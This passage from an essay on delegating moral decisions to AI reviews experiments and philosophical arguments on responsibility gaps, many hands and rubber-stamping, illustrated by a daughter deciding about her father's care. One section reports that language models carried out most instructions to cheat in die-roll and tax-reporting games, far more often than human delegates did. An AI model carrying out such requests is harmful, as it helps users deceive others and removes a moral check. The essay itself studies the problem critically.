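People may also delegate acts they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for a reported one and six cents for a reported six, so they could earn more by lying.

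When people made the reports themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows two, report six". About half were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved almost the same way as those who had to.

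The dial made cheating easy because nobody had to ask for it explicitly. Anna could do something similar without meaning to. She would probably be ashamed to tell an agent to ignore what her father wanted, but she could easily ask it to find somewhere suitable and affordable, and then not ask how it had weighed his wish.

Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so about as often with people as with machines. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants told machines to declare 83% of the income and told people to declare 85%.

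Human and machine delegates differed much more than the requests they received. Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60% of these instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Newer models may refuse more often, but people who delegate to a machine that simply obeys lose the safeguard of a human delegate's conscience. This is also a problem for the case for substitution, which assumes an AI that corrects its user's morals, because people who want to cheat will prefer one that doesn't.

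After both delegating a task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants told Köbis and colleagues that they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

### Paying to involve an AI that decides nothing

An experiment in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Tontrup and Sprigman, comes closest to isolating the wish to shed responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger the code needed to collect the money, but it had no other role. About 35% of participants used ChatGPT, even though it could not improve the decision and made the experiment take much longer.

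People who chose the AI gave the stranger significantly less. People with a stronger concern for others, who would feel worst about keeping the money, were more likely to choose it, so the lower giving can't be explained by selfish people choosing the AI. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to choose it. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of an agent that seems responsible from the effect of putting something between the two people.

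If they are right, the most conscientious people may be especially tempted to delegate. Anna, for example, lies awake over her promise to her father, and she would have less reason to want an AI to share the guilt if she cared less.

Other experiments found no such harm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people delegated about 41% of their decisions to a language model when nobody could tell, but those affected were no worse off on average. Nor did people treat others less generously because they had delegated.

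Delegation can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) used a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups succeeded more often when people chose an artificial agent in advance to play for them. The agent kept to its plan, so nobody could stop contributing halfway through because the others seemed stingy. A person who knows her resolve will weaken can have a good reason to delegate, like a gambler who asks casinos to keep him out.

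These results are compatible because people seem to behave worse when delegation hides what they want and better when it commits them to a generous plan. None of these experiments involved people choosing a machine because they had evidence that it was a better moral judge.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

People who delegate may feel less responsible than they are. The best-known argument that a machine can leave nobody responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

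1. People are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they learn, so neither their makers nor their users have enough control over what they do.
3. So it is unjust to hold the makers or the users responsible for what these machines do.

With ordinary products, control passes from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had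 adjusted itself since leaving the factory, and the owner of the building only switched it on. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake needn't be a sign of bad workmanship.

Matthias thinks society must either give up machines like the lift or face harms for which it can fairly blame nobody, and he considers giving them up unrealistic. He does not conclude that the lift itself is responsible.

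The premise about control is too strong if it requires control over every outcome. A woman who lends her car to a drunk friend can't control how he drives, but she is to blame for lending it. Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning. People who release or use a machine they can't predict may therefore be responsible for taking the risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake.

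The premise about machines is doubtful in Anna's case for a different reason. She can't control how the AI reaches its verdict, but she does control the move, unless an agent signs the contract for her.

It is harder to judge whether Anna knew enough to be responsible. Suppose the AI chose a home for its secure garden, where her father could walk, but the home had closed the garden a month earlier. Anna didn't know this and had no particular reason to check. If she is excused, like a patient who relied on a faulty blood test, it doesn't follow that anyone else is to blame.

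### Many hands

The developer could say that its system makes fewer mistakes than families do, and the regulator could say that it approved the system for that reason. The care home could say that it had updated its website, and Anna could say that she trusted a system everyone had recommended. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a result, each can point to the others, and it may be that no single contribution would have caused the harm on its own.

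The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make responsibility harder to divide, because it is harder to reconstruct what happened. But people can still be responsible when no one knows how to divide the responsibility among them. If five people carelessly drop a piano on a neighbour's car, the neighbour can hold them responsible without working out each person's share.

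When many people contribute to a decision, institutions usually assign each of them duties beforehand. A law could make the developer answer for the accuracy of the facts its system relies on, the care service for testing the system on local cases, and Anna for telling the system the truth about her father. That would not settle who deserves blame for every mistake, but it would give each of them a reason to prevent some.

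Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, anyone who can explain the decision to those it affected, or anyone who can account for it to the public. Those who build or use the system may also not feel obliged to prevent harm. As Matthias points out, insurance can pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. But a payout wouldn't explain to Anna's father why he had to leave home, and the lack of an explanation may be worse for him than having no one to blame.

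Blaming the AI fills none of these gaps. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr warns that the more people treat AI as a moral agent, the easier it is for the companies that build it to avoid responsibility. If Anna and her brother agree that "the AI got it wrong", neither will ask who let it use a year-old description of the home.

### Rubber-stamping

Before he defended handing tragic choices to machines, Danaher worried in *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019) that people would become mere moral patients if they handed over too much. A moral patient is a being to whom others can do right or wrong, whether or not it acts morally itself. Babies and adults are both moral patients, but adults are also agents who decide what to do.

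Danaher thinks machines could reduce this agency in two ways. They could take over activities in which people now exercise it, such as paid work. Or people could drift into merely approving what a machine has decided, which Danaher compares to rubber-stamping. Anna would be rubber-stamping if she saw the word "move" in the verdict and signed the contract without reading further.

Rubber-stamping and the wish to avoid blame could reinforce each other. If Anna contributes little to a decision, she will probably feel that little of it is her fault, which makes it more comfortable to contribute little next time. But a weak sense of responsibility is not an excuse. If a building inspector signs a hundred safety certificates without visiting the buildings, and one of them collapses, people would not blame him less for having done so little, because inspecting the buildings was his job.

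The comparison works less well if Anna has good evidence that the AI judges better than she does. An inspector who doesn't look makes the buildings less safe, but Anna might put her father at greater risk by overruling the AI. In that case, she isn't at fault merely for following it, but she still chose to rely on it and should be able to say why that was reasonable.

### When advice increases responsibility

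In *Blame It on the AI?*, Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Matthias. Drawing on Aristotle, they set out four conditions for moral responsibility and argue that an artificial moral advisor does not meet them, so users cannot pass their responsibility to it. Using it may even increase their responsibility, because ignorance can excuse a person and a good advisor removes ignorance.

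Suppose Anna had never heard that people with dementia often become more confused after a move. If she moved her father and he got worse, she could honestly say she hadn't known. She can't say that once the AI has told her, so if she goes ahead without asking the home how it helps new residents settle, she is more to blame than she would have been without the advice.

This argument works best for auxiliary enhancement. A substitutive system that gives only a verdict leaves Anna as ignorant as before, so it doesn't increase her responsibility in this way. That makes a bare verdict more attractive to people who want to avoid blame, since they may prefer not to know the facts that someone trying to decide well would ask for.

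| What happens | What Anna controls | Who should answer for a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI explains the risks and she follows its advice | The decision, with the main facts in front of her | Mainly Anna, though the developer answers for false information |
| The AI gives a bare verdict and she carries it out | Whether to trust it and whether to sign | Anna for relying on it, the developer for a faulty verdict |
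| An agent signs the contract after a vague instruction | The instruction and whether to check | Anna for the instruction, the developer for letting the agent sign without asking |
| The law requires her to obey | Very little, if she can't afford the penalty | Mainly the legislators and the developer |

The same reasoning applies to organisations. In *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021) argue that managers should not use artificial moral advisors to offload responsibility for business decisions. A manager who dismisses forty people on an AI's recommendation has less of an excuse than Anna, because the manager has more power to test the system first.

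People who delegate a decision to a machine to escape blame may succeed, but they may also get less credit when things go well. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if he had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. In another, people held an AI more responsible when the wrongdoing was their own than when it was someone else's. But observers in a further study gave people less credit for delegating to a machine than to a person.

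### Telling the motives apart

The experiments so far can't cleanly separate people who delegate to get a better decision from people who delegate to escape blame. Hüholt and Szech kept the AI's quality secret, so people with either motive could say that it would decide better. In Tontrup and Sprigman's game, the AI could not improve the decision, so nobody could have delegated to get a better one.

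A more informative experiment would tell participants how accurate the AI was and separately vary how much blame they could avoid. Researchers would need to be able to check the results of the decisions. For instance, participants could choose which of two health programmes should receive a real donation, based only on which prevents more deaths, after a completed trial had already shown the answer. They could decide alone, see the AI's recommendation and then decide, or leave the decision to the AI.

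Some participants would learn that the AI was right 60% of the time and others that it was right 90%. Within each group, half would know that a letter to the charity would name them as the person responsible, whether or not they delegated. The other half would stay anonymous if they delegated. People who wanted to prevent deaths would delegate much more to the accurate AI, and the letter would make little difference to them. People who wanted to avoid blame would delegate less when the letter named them, and would care less about accuracy. With about 275 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 28% and 18%.

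An experiment on why people delegate moral decisions should make delegating take as long as deciding, so that participants don't delegate just to save effort. It would also help to let participants see the AI's recommendation and then decide for themselves. They would get most of the benefit of a better judge but couldn't use the AI as an excuse, so a person who turns down this option and delegates blindly probably wants something other than a better decision.

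Researchers could also test whether people care more about making the right decision or about not having to answer for it. They could offer a choice between an AI that is right 90% of the time, whose user must sign for the result, and one that is right 70% of the time, whose user stays anonymous. Anyone who chose the second would be accepting twenty more wrong decisions in every hundred to avoid being identified.

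Anna could try a rough version of this on herself. Before opening the AI's verdict, she could promise to tell her father and brother that she had chosen to follow it and would answer for the result. If she still wanted to follow it, she would probably be doing so for her father's sake. If the promise made her want to think for another week instead, she might have been hoping for an excuse.
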